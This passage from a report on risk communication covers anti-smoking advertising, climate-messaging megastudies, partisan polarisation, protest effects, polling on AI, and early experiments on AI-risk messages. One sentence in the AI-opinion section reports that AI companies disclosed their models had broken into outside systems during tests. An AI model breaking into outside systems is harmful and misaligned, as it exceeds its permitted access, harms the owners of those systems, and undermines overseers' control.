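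These comparisons probably undervalue messages, because an evaluation that adjusts for taxes and smoking bans leaves out any part the campaign played in getting them passed. Legislators find it easier to tax cigarettes or ban smoking in bars once voters believe that smoke is dangerous, and most voters are non-smokers. In the 2013 experiment, 43.1% of non-smokers in the markets with extra advertising talked to friends or family about the dangers of smoking, compared with 35.7% elsewhere. Counting quit attempts cannot show whether such conversations lead to laws.

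### After the advertisements stopped

The US government has largely stopped campaigning against smoking. It laid off nearly all the staff of the CDC's smoking office on 1 April 2025, and the CDC's Tips campaign went off the air around September. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Efforts to help smokers quit stall under Trump* (2026) reports that the CDC recently offered states $40 million to show old advertisements, down from the usual $65 million, and will not make new ones. The FDA has a campaign for teenagers, The Real Cost, but the American Lung Association could not find out how long it ran in 2025 or how many people it reached.

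The end of Tips also provides some evidence of its effect. An organisation that runs telephone quitlines in 19 states received 25% fewer calls in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Calls fell by about 45% in Texas, but by 25% in California and 18% in New York, which both kept some advertising of their own. This is the pattern we would expect if the Tips advertisements had been prompting calls. However, the federal government also delayed its grants to the states in 2025, and some states cut back or suspended their quitlines, so reduced service may explain part of the drop.

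It is too early to see any effect on smoking itself. Tips aired for most of 2025, when adult smoking reached its record low of 9%. The 2026 figures will reflect a year with little national advertising, but also the first full year of higher cigarette taxes in Indiana and Maine.

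## Large experiments on climate messages and collective action

Among the hazards on which researchers have tested messages at length, climate change is the closest comparison to catastrophic AI risk, because in both cases people become safer only if a great many others act too, or if governments do. By contrast, a smoker who quits lowers her own risk of cancer, and a household that installs a radon fan breathes cleaner air whatever the neighbours do. Someone who gives up flying barely lowers her own risk from climate change, because the carbon dioxide she saves is tiny compared with what everyone else emits.

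Frightening messages about the environment had almost no effect in Bigsby and Albarracín's pooled experiments. Researchers have since run several megastudies to find out what works better.

### Eleven interventions in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, which ran from July 2022 to July 2023. The team collected 36 proposed interventions from researchers around the world and chose 11, each designed to take about five minutes at most. One group wrote a letter for a small child to read in 2055. Others read about successful protests, or learned that 99% of climate scientists agree on the cause of global warming. Another read, in a deliberately gloomy article, that people who worry about melting glaciers are "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The comparison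 group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. The analysis covers 59,440 people.

Participants then rated four statements about climate change, rated nine policies, and said whether they would share a post about eating less meat. Finally, they could have real trees planted by doing a dull task. Each page showed 60 numbers, and they had to pick out every number with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each finished page paid for one tree, up to eight, and people could stop whenever they liked.

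A different intervention worked best for each of the three easier outcomes. Making climate change feel closer to home raised belief by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, writing the letter raised support for policies by 2.6 points, and the gloomy article increased willingness to share the post by 12.1%. No intervention increased tree planting, and several reduced it, including these three.

The gains in belief and policy support were small partly because both were already high, with belief averaging about 86 out of 100 and policy support 72. The interventions changed beliefs most among people who were unsure.

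The gloomy article made people more willing to spread the word but less willing to work for a tree. One reason is that agreeing to post takes a second, while eight pages of numbers take effort, so a brief surge of feeling might be enough only for the post. Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that the article made the problem look so large that planting a few trees seemed futile. The experiment's results give some grounds for that feeling. Participants' work got 333,333 trees planted, and the team expects that, once grown, they will absorb about as much carbon dioxide each year as powering 1,260 American homes produces, or roughly one home for every 47 participants.

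Fatigue may also explain why some interventions reduced tree planting. People had signed up for a survey of about 15 minutes, and the interventions that reduced planting were the ones that took longest, while the comparison group had to spend only ten seconds reading Dickens. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the shorter interventions appeared to increase planting, although some of the reductions remained. Another intervention also points towards fatigue, because it reduced planting without any gloomy content. It invited people to join their fellow citizens in cutting emissions and then asked 15 questions about the invitation. Helplessness may have added to the effect of the frightening article, but the experiment is weak evidence that fear paralyses people.

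The evidence of backlash is stronger. Among people whose belief in climate change was below about 65 out of 100, the gloomy article reduced support for climate policies. These people were a minority of the sample, so they barely affected the average, but an audience with more doubters could react worse overall. Even the doubters became more willing to share the post, so a campaign that counted shares would have missed the drop in their policy support.

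Experts did not anticipate these results. In a linked experiment, academics and members of the public predicted how well the interventions would work in the United States. The academics' predictions were more accurate than the public's for belief and policy support, but for tree planting, neither group did better than assuming that no intervention would have an effect.

### Seventeen interventions and a letter to a representative

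Planting a tree is an individual action, but the actions that matter most for a collective harm are political. Madalina Vlasceanu therefore helped lead a second megastudy, on advocacy in the United States. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) report testing 17 interventions on 31,324 people. The comparison group watched a five-minute video on tying knots, which took about as long as the interventions and so avoided the difference in length that had distorted the tree-planting result.

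The researchers combined people's responses into three measures of advocacy and one of personal lifestyle.

| Measure | What it combined | Most effective intervention | Gain, on a 100-point scale | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public awareness | Newsletter sign-ups, willingness to share a video, commitments to march and to talk about climate | Collective efficacy with emotional benefits | 10 | 0.30 |
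| Political | A petition, a letter to a representative, a commitment to support climate-friendly candidates | Collective efficacy with emotional benefits | 6 | 0.16 |
| Financial | A donation, a commitment to leave banks that fund fossil fuels | Moral appeal to purity | 6 | 0.21 |
| Lifestyle | Commitments to fly less and eat less beef | Correcting beliefs about personal risk | 6 | 0.26 |

The public awareness score averages yes-or-no answers with ratings of how firmly people committed themselves, so the gain of 10 points doesn't mean that ten more people in every hundred did something. Part of the gain may be somewhat firmer commitments. The rankings are also uncertain, because on each measure the runner-up was statistically indistinguishable from the winner.

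The intervention that did best on the first two measures described successful campaigns, such as the Sunrise Movement's, which helped advance American climate policy. Participants also read that taking action would make them happier and help them form deep connections with others, and were asked to write about such experiences. In follow-up experiments, the evidence of success and the emotional benefits worked better together than either did alone. An intervention that combined frightening facts with possible solutions, much as Witte's model recommends, was less effective. The two texts differed in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of hope against fear. But people who already know that a danger is serious may gain more from evidence that others have made progress than from another description of the danger.

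The kind of efficacy a message conveys matters. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 approaches on 7,624 Americans. Information about carbon footprints, and about how much various actions reduce emissions, convinced people that these actions would help if many people took them, but it did not make people intend to take them. Someone can accept that a million vegetarians would reduce emissions and still see no sign that a million people are about to give up meat, whereas a story about a successful campaign offers a sign that many people will act.

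Goldwert and colleagues also tested two ways of presenting climate change as a personal danger. One described it as the century's biggest threat to global health and listed heat stress, allergies and infectious disease. This message seemed to increase financial advocacy slightly, but the effect was no longer significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. The other asked participants whether climate change was raising the price of energy, food and healthcare, and corrected their mistakes. Participants then wrote about the problem that would disrupt their own lives most and how they might get involved. This risk correction produced the largest gain in lifestyle commitments and was among the better interventions for advocacy. The difference fits the earlier finding that fear appeals work better when they address the reader's own susceptibility, though the risk correction also asked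 people to think about taking action.

The moral appeal described national parks as sacred places that pollution was defiling. It used the idea of purity because conservatives in the United States tend to value purity more than liberals do, and climate divides the parties so that few messages reach both. Among Republicans, the appeal raised financial advocacy by 7 points, while most of the other interventions did little. Among Democrats, collective efficacy with emotional benefits had the largest effect on public awareness advocacy (9 points) and political advocacy (4 points), and writing to a future adult had the largest effect on financial advocacy (7 points). Neither the health message nor the risk correction had the largest effect on any kind of advocacy among Democrats.

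The Republican result calls for some caution. Testing 17 interventions on three kinds of advocacy gives 51 comparisons among Republicans. If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value as low as this one (.005) about one time in five. But the same appeal had nearly the same effect in the whole sample, which makes a fluke less likely.

The two outcomes closest to real action were whether participants wrote to their representative and whether they wrote in favour of climate action. The researchers forwarded what they wrote. In the comparison group, 41% wrote. A patriotic message, which presented climate change as a threat to the American way of life, raised the odds of writing by 27%. That corresponds to 47% of people writing, or about 6 extra letters per 100 people, with a plausible range of about 3 to 9. Letters in favour of climate action increased by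 a similar proportion. This message was not among the best on the combined political score, so a campaigner who chose by that score would have missed the most effective message for getting people to write.

The letters took little effort to send, though. People typed them into a box in a survey they already had open, and anything of ten characters or more counted if it expressed a clear opinion. For the other action, people divided $10 between themselves and an environmental organisation. The moral appeal raised the average gift by about 70 cents, but the researchers carried out the choices of only 100 participants, so each choice had about a 1-in-300 chance of taking effect.

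The researchers presented the requests in random order, and people did less of whatever came later. A campaign that wants letters should probably ask for them first.

### Commands and polite requests

Organisations often choose their wording by asking people what they like. A trial with Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest movement, suggests that this can mislead them. In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) tested advertisements for the movement's local talks on more than 350,000 Facebook users in and around Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford. Some made a polite request, while others told people not to stand by idly. The pictures showed a flood, a protest or a diverse group of participants.

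People in earlier focus groups had said they preferred the polite version, but LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) reports that the commands got more clicks, and that pairing a command with a picture of a flood did best. Pictures of diverse participants, which the researchers had included to make outsiders feel welcome, did worse than pictures of floods.

In LSE's *Tell, don't ask* (2026), Ganga Shreedhar, who led the trial, says she thinks a gentle tone beside a picture of an emergency makes the emergency less believable. This is a plausible explanation for the result, but we can't tell from clicks why people clicked. Responses also varied by city. People in Cardiff responded less than people in Birmingham despite their higher flood risk, perhaps because they don't know about the risk or don't connect it with climate change.

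The result seems to contradict the research on reactance, in which commands made readers angrier and less persuaded. The two may be compatible, because a click rate counts only the people who respond. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Shreedhar et al. (2026) on “Tell don’t ask”*, reports click rates of about 2% for the best advertisement in the best city and around 1.5% in the other two. Suppose one advertisement attracts 20 people in 1,000 and annoys 100, while another attracts 15 and annoys nobody. The first gets more clicks, but it may lose the movement more goodwill than it gains. Because most people never click, the focus groups may even have been right about how most people would feel.

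Shreedhar's summary, "Asking nicely backfires", goes too far. The polite advertisements attracted fewer people than the commands, but they still attracted some, and the trial did not show that they put anyone off. The researchers also could not count who came to the talks. The commands look like the better choice for a group that needs a few dozen recruits, but a group that needs a whole electorate to tolerate it would also want to measure annoyance.

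A much more intensive form of persuasion also affected people's views and their actions differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults for about seven minutes about a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or child poverty. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. To be counted as signing, people had to go to a separate website and give their name and email address.

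The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that won the most signatures. Instructing the model to pack the conversation with facts was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but in the second experiment it increased signing the least of eight strategies, by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies increased it the most, by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If this holds elsewhere, a campaign needs information to win over doubters and something else, such as a definite plan for action, to mobilise its supporters.

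The evidence that the two effects are unrelated is weaker than the evidence that both exist. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment, but with so few versions the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, so there was little variation to explain.

### Bringing the future closer

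Climate campaigners have also tried to overcome the problem of delay. Psychologists use the term "psychological distance" for how remote a harm feels in time, place or the kind of people it affects. In the 63-country experiment, the intervention that raised belief most was meant to reduce this distance. People read about recent disasters in their own region and wrote about how climate change would affect their families and communities.

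Such exercises may not work by reducing distance. In Sinclair and colleagues' experiment, people who imagined living through a bad future that society could have prevented had the strongest intentions to act, closely followed by those who wrote a letter to a child who would read it as an adult. Neither exercise made climate change feel closer. Both made people angrier, but the first also made them more afraid, while the second made them more hopeful and determined. However, Sinclair and colleagues measured intentions, and the 63-country experiment shows how easily an effect can disappear when the action takes effort.

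*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of receiving a letter, which takes less time and thought than writing one, on 1,654 American parents. Some gave their child's name, age and location and chose a picture of the child as an adult. An AI model then wrote to them as that child in 2050, describing life in one future where society had acted on climate change and another where it had not. A second group got similar letters from a stranger, and a third read a factual report on the same two futures.

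Both kinds of letter made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050. Neither had a detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies or on whether parents gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. A letter from a parent's own child had no more effect than one from a stranger. The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that presenting two vivid futures side by side may have made the better one seem harder to reach.

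The experiments had different comparison groups, so they don't establish that writing works and reading doesn't. Writing was compared with a passage of Dickens, a video about knots or no task, whereas the AI letters were compared with a report that contained the same information about the climate. Writing might still have more effect, because the parents only had to read, while the writers had to list what they had done and still meant to do for the child, and to say how they wanted to be remembered, which is close to making a promise.

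The gap in results is also small. Writing raised policy support by 2.6 points out of 100, which equals about 0.16 on a scale from 1 to 7. The 95% intervals for the AI letters reached 0.18 for the stranger and 0.14 for the child, so the experiment could have missed an effect nearly as large as the one from writing. The letters might also have added as much as 9 or 10 percentage points to donations. Settling the question would require randomly assigning people to write a letter, receive one or do neither.

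Dropout probably did not hide a benefit of the letters. The analysis includes only parents who opened both futures, 659 in the report group and 480 in the group with letters from their child. If the groups began at equal size, more parents gave up on the letters than on the report. Those who continued with the letters were probably more interested, which should have made the letters seem more effective than they were.

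### Beyond a single sitting

The megastudies measured what people did within minutes of paying close attention to a message. Few people pay such close attention to a real campaign, as the click rates on Facebook show.

Goldwert and colleagues invited their participants back after two weeks, and 8,161, about a quarter, returned. None of the interventions had a detectable effect by then. The small sample, which the researchers gave as the reason, explains only part of this result. With about 450 people per group, the study could detect an effect of 0.30 almost every time, so it should have detected the best intervention's effect on public awareness if that effect had fully lasted. The effect had probably shrunk, unless the people who returned were unusually hard to influence. Smaller effects, such as the 0.16 for political advocacy, could have lasted without being detected.

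A single online session is also an odd setting for studying collective efficacy, because each participant decides alone and never learns whether anyone else joined in. In a real campaign, people soon see how many others turn up. Depending on the turnout, this may convince them that others will act or undo any effect the advertisement had.

Repetition might make the effects last, as it seems to have done for anti-smoking advertisements. In *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment*, people used an app to record what they did about the climate, and some regularly saw moral arguments for acting. Those who saw the arguments had a 34% higher rate of civic and political action than those who did not. They recorded at least one such action on 18 of the 56 days, compared with 16 for the others. The actions were self-reported and ranged from looking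 up information to joining a campaign group, so many were small.

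## What opinion surveys show about division, fatigue and visible events

Eight weeks is a long time for an experiment on messages, but some kinds of backlash could take years to appear. A warning might persuade most of its first readers, then put off one party's voters once the other party adopts it. People might also start to ignore a warning after hearing it many times. Pollsters who repeat the same question for decades can detect changes like these, although they usually have to infer the causes.

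### How American opinion on climate divided

Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* reports that 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed human pollution for global warming in 2001. By March 2026 the figures were 90% and 28%, and the gap between the parties had grown from 20 percentage points to 62. Agreement fell 24 points among Republicans and rose 18 among Democrats, though some people may have changed parties rather than their minds. *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication* (Hart and Nisbet, 2012) cites gaps of 16 points in 2003 and 29 in 2008, so most of the widening came after 2008.

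Other wordings give different percentages but a similar gap. Pew also lets people answer that there is no solid evidence of warming, or that they aren't sure. NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026) reports that 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans attributed warming to human activity when given those options. The gap on policy is about as wide. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans think the federal government does too little about climate change, and that gap has been at least 51 points since Pew first asked in 2018.

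A campaigner who watched only the national average would miss the partisan divide. In 2026, 44% of Americans worried "a great deal" about climate change, close to the record of 46% in 2020. Among Republicans the share was 6%, the lowest Gallup has found.

### Why the parties moved apart

Few voters have time to study climate science, so many take their own party's position as a shortcut. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes how people can follow cues from their own party almost mechanically, and how cues from the other party can push them away in the same manner. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 polls with a computer analysis of news coverage and found that Republicans' doubts about climate change tracked what party leaders, especially Democrats, said in the news. Politicians may also speak up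 more when the public is already arguing, so they also ran an experiment with 3,000 people to test whether the cues themselves had an effect.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared climate change with evolution, which many American conservatives also doubt but politicians argue about much less. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more sceptical about climate change but no more sceptical about evolution. Distrust of scientists alone should have produced the same pattern for both subjects.

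Another explanation is organised denial, which publicises doubt, a method taken from the tobacco industry. *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016) covers 40,785 texts from 164 organisations that had questioned climate change, and finds that corporate money influenced what they wrote about. It doesn't show that the public read these texts. McCright, Charters and colleagues (2015) tested the effect of denial on people more directly, by giving them one of four arguments for climate action, such as public health or national security, with or without a message denying climate change. The arguments for action had little or no effect, while the denial message reduced belief in climate change, most of all among conservatives.

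In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula argue that there is little evidence that the climate denial campaign reached voters directly. George Marshall, who founded the charity Climate Outreach, replies that oil companies and think tanks supplied the story that others then told. Both could be right, because a think tank that convinces a senator does not need to reach the senator's voters.

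People may also deny a problem because they dislike the remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014) tested this in four studies in *Solution Aversion*. According to IFLScience, 22% of Republicans accepted scientists' estimate of future warming when the proposed remedy was taxes or regulation, compared with 55% when it was new technology promoted through the free market. A study about crime found a similar effect among liberals, with supporters of gun control becoming more sceptical of the problem when they disliked the solution.

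But Republicans don't reject every form of regulation. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a survey by climate communication researchers at Yale and George Mason University, found that 56% of conservative Republican voters supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant, while 11% thought global warming should be a high priority for the president and Congress. Many therefore support a remedy without prioritising the problem. Solution aversion alone also can't explain why the gap grew, unless people heard more about the unwelcome remedies over time. The timing fits party cues better, because those did become more common. The University of Michigan's *Polarization of climate change news is no hoax* (2020) reports that partisan voices came to dominate American climate coverage over thirty years.

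### The boomerang result and later tests

Republicans may react against ordinary climate messages as well as against Democratic leaders. Hart and Nisbet had 240 adults read made-up news stories about how climate change could harm the health of different groups. The stories widened the gap between the parties and made Republicans less supportive of climate policies. Hart and Nisbet think partisan readers look for reasons to see the victims as unlike themselves. The participants were divided by party and by story, so each group of Republicans probably contained only a few dozen people.

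Zhou (2016) also found boomerang effects when he gave Republicans messages designed to win them over. The effects were two to three times as large among the third of Republicans who were strongly interested in politics. If that means two to three times the average effect, the other two-thirds reacted at most half as strongly as the average, and perhaps not at all.

Larger bodies of evidence suggest that such results are unusual. Researchers who pooled 76 experiments with 76,033 people found a small positive effect on climate attitudes, about 0.08 standard deviations, and no reliable difference by political affiliation. They expected the true effect in a new experiment to fall between −0.04 and 0.19, so any boomerang effect would probably be very small. Hart and Nisbet had relied on a 2010 study by Nyhan and Reifler in which correcting partisans' mistaken beliefs sometimes strengthened those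 beliefs. Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found almost no sign of this.

Some messages can still backfire with some people, as the gloomy article in the 63-country experiment did among people who doubted climate change. But campaigners have little reason to expect every message to Republicans to backfire. The polls and experiments also conflict less than they seem to, because a single article may slightly raise a Republican reader's concern while years of hearing Democrats champion the cause reduce it.

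### Worry, fatigue and false alarms

Gallup's polls don't support a strict version of some psychologists' suggestion that people have a finite pool of worry, so that anyone who starts worrying about AI must worry less about something else. *Big Worries* (2026) reports that the average share of Americans who worry a great deal across 16 national issues was 38% in March 2020, 46% in March 2025 and 43% in March 2026. If the total were fixed, it would not have grown by a fifth in five years. People who worry about one problem also tend to worry about others. UPI (2026) reports that at least half of Democrats worried a great deal about every environmental problem on Gallup's list, while no more than 38% of Republicans worried that much about any of them.

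The pandemic was a better test because it gave everyone a new worry. Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same British people in April 2019 and June 2020 and found that they took climate change no less seriously the second time.

A new issue can take attention away from an old one without making anyone less worried about the old one, because a newspaper has only one front page and a legislature has only a few hundred hours a year.

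Polls also give little support to the idea that repeated warnings exhaust people. After decades of climate news, 32% of Americans told Gallup in 2026 that the news exaggerates the problem, up only slightly from 30% in 2006. A record 44% said the news underestimates it. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 42% of voters wanted candidates to talk about global warming more often and 23% wanted them to talk about it less. Half of conservative Republicans wanted to hear less, but 76% of liberal Democrats wanted to hear more, which suggests that people tire mostly of messages they disagree with. Voters were also more interested in news about how warming affects the cost of living (56%) than in news about whether it is happening (38%).

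Hopelessness may be a bigger danger than boredom. *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that 69% of Democrats think countries will not do enough about climate change, 18 points more than four years earlier. The Trump administration's reversal of climate policies may have caused this pessimism, regardless of what campaigners said. But the pessimism still erodes the collective efficacy that the best messages in the American advocacy megastudy tried to build.

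A related fear is that people stop listening after false alarms. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings turn out to be false. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people for each standard-deviation increase in an area's false-alarm rate. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found that the false-alarm rate in their county did not predict whether they took shelter. Deaths matter more than self-reported behaviour, but places with many false alarms may also have weaker houses or more tornadoes at night.

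There is much less evidence about missed deadlines. The most famous study, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), described a small group that expected a flood in December 1954 and supposedly preached harder when it didn't come. Thomas Kelly, who went through the researchers' papers, reported in 2025 that the group had broken up and stopped recruiting. The study was also about believers, while campaigners mostly need to know how a missed date affects everyone else. Gallup's figures on exaggeration are somewhat reassuring, since climate campaigners have announced many deadlines since 2006. But these figures can't show what would happen to a cause that most people knew only for one dramatic prediction.

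### Warm winters and disruptive protest

Climate change is hard to see, but people notice a warm winter. In 2012, 2016 and 2017, clear majorities of Americans told Gallup that their winter had been unusually warm, and each time the share who worried a great deal about climate change was at least five points higher than the year before. Three winters are a small sample, and the 2017 increase may have had more to do with Democrats' alarm at Donald Trump's election than with the weather.

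Protesters try to create visible events of their own, often disruptive ones. In April 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil blockaded oil depots, and Social Change Lab, which studies protest, had YouGov survey about 2,000 people before, during and after. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss* reports that 56% opposed the protests and only 18% supported them. Yet average support for measures such as ending new oil and gas licences hardly changed, going from 4.61 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale. The confidence interval rules out a drop in support of more than about 0.03 standard deviations, at least in the first few weeks.

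In November 2022, Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab had YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect, in which extreme activists make moderate ones look more reasonable. Support for climate policies rose too, but a United Nations climate conference took place at the same time, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil were no more likely to support the policies. There was weak evidence that people who already disliked environmental groups turned further against them.

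A randomised experiment avoids the problem of the conference. In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt describes showing 2,573 British adults one of 100 real news articles about disruptive protests, while 649 others read nothing. The articles raised the share who named the environment as a top national problem by 13%, from a baseline of 13%. (The increase is presumably in percentage points, since the sample was too small to detect a rise from 13% to 15%.) Support for environmental policies rose by 3%, and the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5%. The articles seem to have made readers think more about the environment but want less to do with the protesters.

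Two other teams also found that people judge activists separately from their cause. Joly reports that people disliked obstructive protests without turning against the protesters' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes similar results from 178 Australian students and 511 British adults.

The main contrary evidence is *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, an experiment in which people read about protesters who blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. This lowered support for both the activists and climate policies, with larger drops for more extreme tactics, and did not increase support for moderate groups. The findings may differ because some of the protests were more extreme than others. It is also uncertain whether protests would harm a newer cause as little as they harmed the climate cause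 in Britain. Social Change Lab suspects that radical groups help most in a large movement, where the public can easily tell them apart from the moderates.

### Opinion on AI up to the middle of 2026

Americans are more worried than hopeful about AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 56% of 1,007 likely voters polled on 10 and 11 June were more concerned than excited, while 18% were more excited than concerned. In Britain, Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,055 adults the same week and report in *AI* that attitudes have become more negative over three years. The most common worries are about everyday use. In a survey of about 30,700 people by DSIT (2026), the British government's technology department, 74% were concerned about inaccurate information, 69% about privacy and security, and 63% about lost jobs.

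Democrats and Republicans in the US barely differ on AI safety. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The largest party gap on any measure was 11 points, on export controls, which Republicans favoured more. These gaps are smaller than the 20 points that already separated the parties on the cause of global warming in 2001. If voters split on climate because they followed their party's leaders, they could also split on AI once the leaders of one party make AI safety their own issue.

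People can support AI safety legislation without giving AI much priority. DSIT found that 80% of British adults agreed that legislation was needed to make AI safer. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name, without a list, the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. An estimated 9% would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and similar weapons and 25% for events such as asteroid strikes. The two surveys were more than a year apart and covered different topics. People could want safer AI without ever having thought about extinction, so the 80% is poor evidence of alarm about catastrophic AI risk.

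The format of a survey question can affect people's answers even when the subject is extinction. When YouGov listed AI among possible causes of extinction in 2023, about 17% of people picked it. Some of them may never have thought of AI as a danger until they saw it on the list, or may have been too embarrassed to suggest it themselves.

The AI Policy Institute's poll shows how much wording can change apparent support for holding back more powerful AI until it is safe.

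| What people could choose | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Agree or disagree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control | 82% |
| A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or no regulation | 63% |
| The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% |

A campaigner could truthfully quote the 82% and an opponent the 21%. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, and the statement about control mentions no downside or alternative. Support for banning local data centres also varied with the question, from 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules to 38% when the alternative came with safeguards.

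A claimed drop in concern about losing control of AI, from 67% to 36%, means little unless both figures come from the same question. The drop is 31 points, and offering a different alternative was enough to move support for a ban by 42. For comparison, American worry about climate change took nine years, from 2011 to 2020, to rise by 21 points. The AI Policy Institute found that 84% of voters agreed that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. That wording encourages agreement, but the result is still hard to reconcile with such a large drop in concern.

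These polls are only a baseline for measuring whether opinion changed later in 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests and AI became an issue in the midterm campaign. A poll of about 1,000 people has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, and the margin for a change between two such polls is about 6. If the break-ins moved opinion by about five points, as a warm winter seems to, a single repeat of the June poll could easily miss the change. Pollsters would be more likely to detect it with larger samples and a question about how AI ranks among other problems, because a question on which 84% already agree leaves little room for a rise.

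## What experiments on AI risk messages have found

Researchers did not begin testing whether warnings of an AI catastrophe change people's minds until around 2023. In an early test for the Dutch campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, Georgiadis (2023) found that news items about extinction from AI could make Americans and Dutch people more aware of the danger. Researchers have since studied which tone works best, whether talk of extinction distracts people from other harms, and whether people act on what they read.

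### Fearful and hopeful articles

For her master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups, and she posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. Three groups each read a different article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe if somebody misused it or it got out of control. One article described only the dangers, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group served as a comparison. Lightspeed Grants, which supports work on existential risk, helped pay for the participants.

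| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk of extinction | Highest after the fearful article, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher after all three articles, with no reliable difference between them |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Highest after the fearful article |
| Intention to read or talk about the risks | Slightly higher after the fearful and hopeful articles |

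On a seven-point scale of existential risk, 9% of people who read the fearful article chose the top level, compared with 2% of the comparison group. With about 300 people in each group, the true difference is probably between 3 and 11 percentage points. Readers of the fearful article were also a third as likely as the comparison group to choose the lowest level. They found the article less credible than readers found the others, which probably weakened its effect.

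Average support for regulation was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles could easily be chance. An automatic summary posted under the dissertation overstates this result by saying that a hopeful appeal creates greater support for regulation. Johanna thinks the hopeful article's readers supported regulation partly because they were more convinced that it would work (response efficacy, in Witte's model). However, people who felt more fear also supported regulation more. Under Witte's model, the mixed article should have done best because it presented both the threat and the remedy, but it did not clearly beat the other two on any outcome.

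The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the differences between the groups, because Johanna randomly assigned which article people read, not how they felt. Someone who already worried about AI may have felt more fear while reading and also been more willing to support a pause, whatever the article said. A member of the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that, because the study used only one article for each tone, something other than tone could have produced an article's effect. Johanna also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

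The audience was also fairly new to the subject. The Observatory had measured awareness of the risk at 7% in early 2023 and 12% by the middle of the year. An article that introduces an idea can change more minds than one that repeats it, so the same texts might have less effect today.

In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about harm from AI and rated their concern before and after. Every story raised concern, but stories about identifiable victims raised it more than stories about statistics. Readers also rated the stories about victims as more vivid, which the researchers think explains the difference.

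This result doesn't necessarily contradict the failed attempt to replicate the classic finding that people give more to a named victim than to a statistic. This experiment measured concern rather than donations, and a vivid story could easily make a danger feel more real without making people more generous.

Asking people whether a message has worried them gives much weaker evidence. In a small pilot by Wilson, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after spending an average of three minutes with educational material. They knew what the material was meant to do, and it is hard to tell someone who has just warned you about a catastrophe that you are no more concerned than before.

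### Extinction headlines and present harms

Some critics object to extinction warnings, even effective ones, because they think the warnings draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this suits the technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this argument in three experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024 (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

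Hoes and Gilardi showed three groups of participants five headlines each, with short introductions. One group read about AI's existential threats, another about its present harms and the third about its benefits. A comparison group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

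The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, compared with seeing no headlines. An asterisk marks changes that were still statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests.

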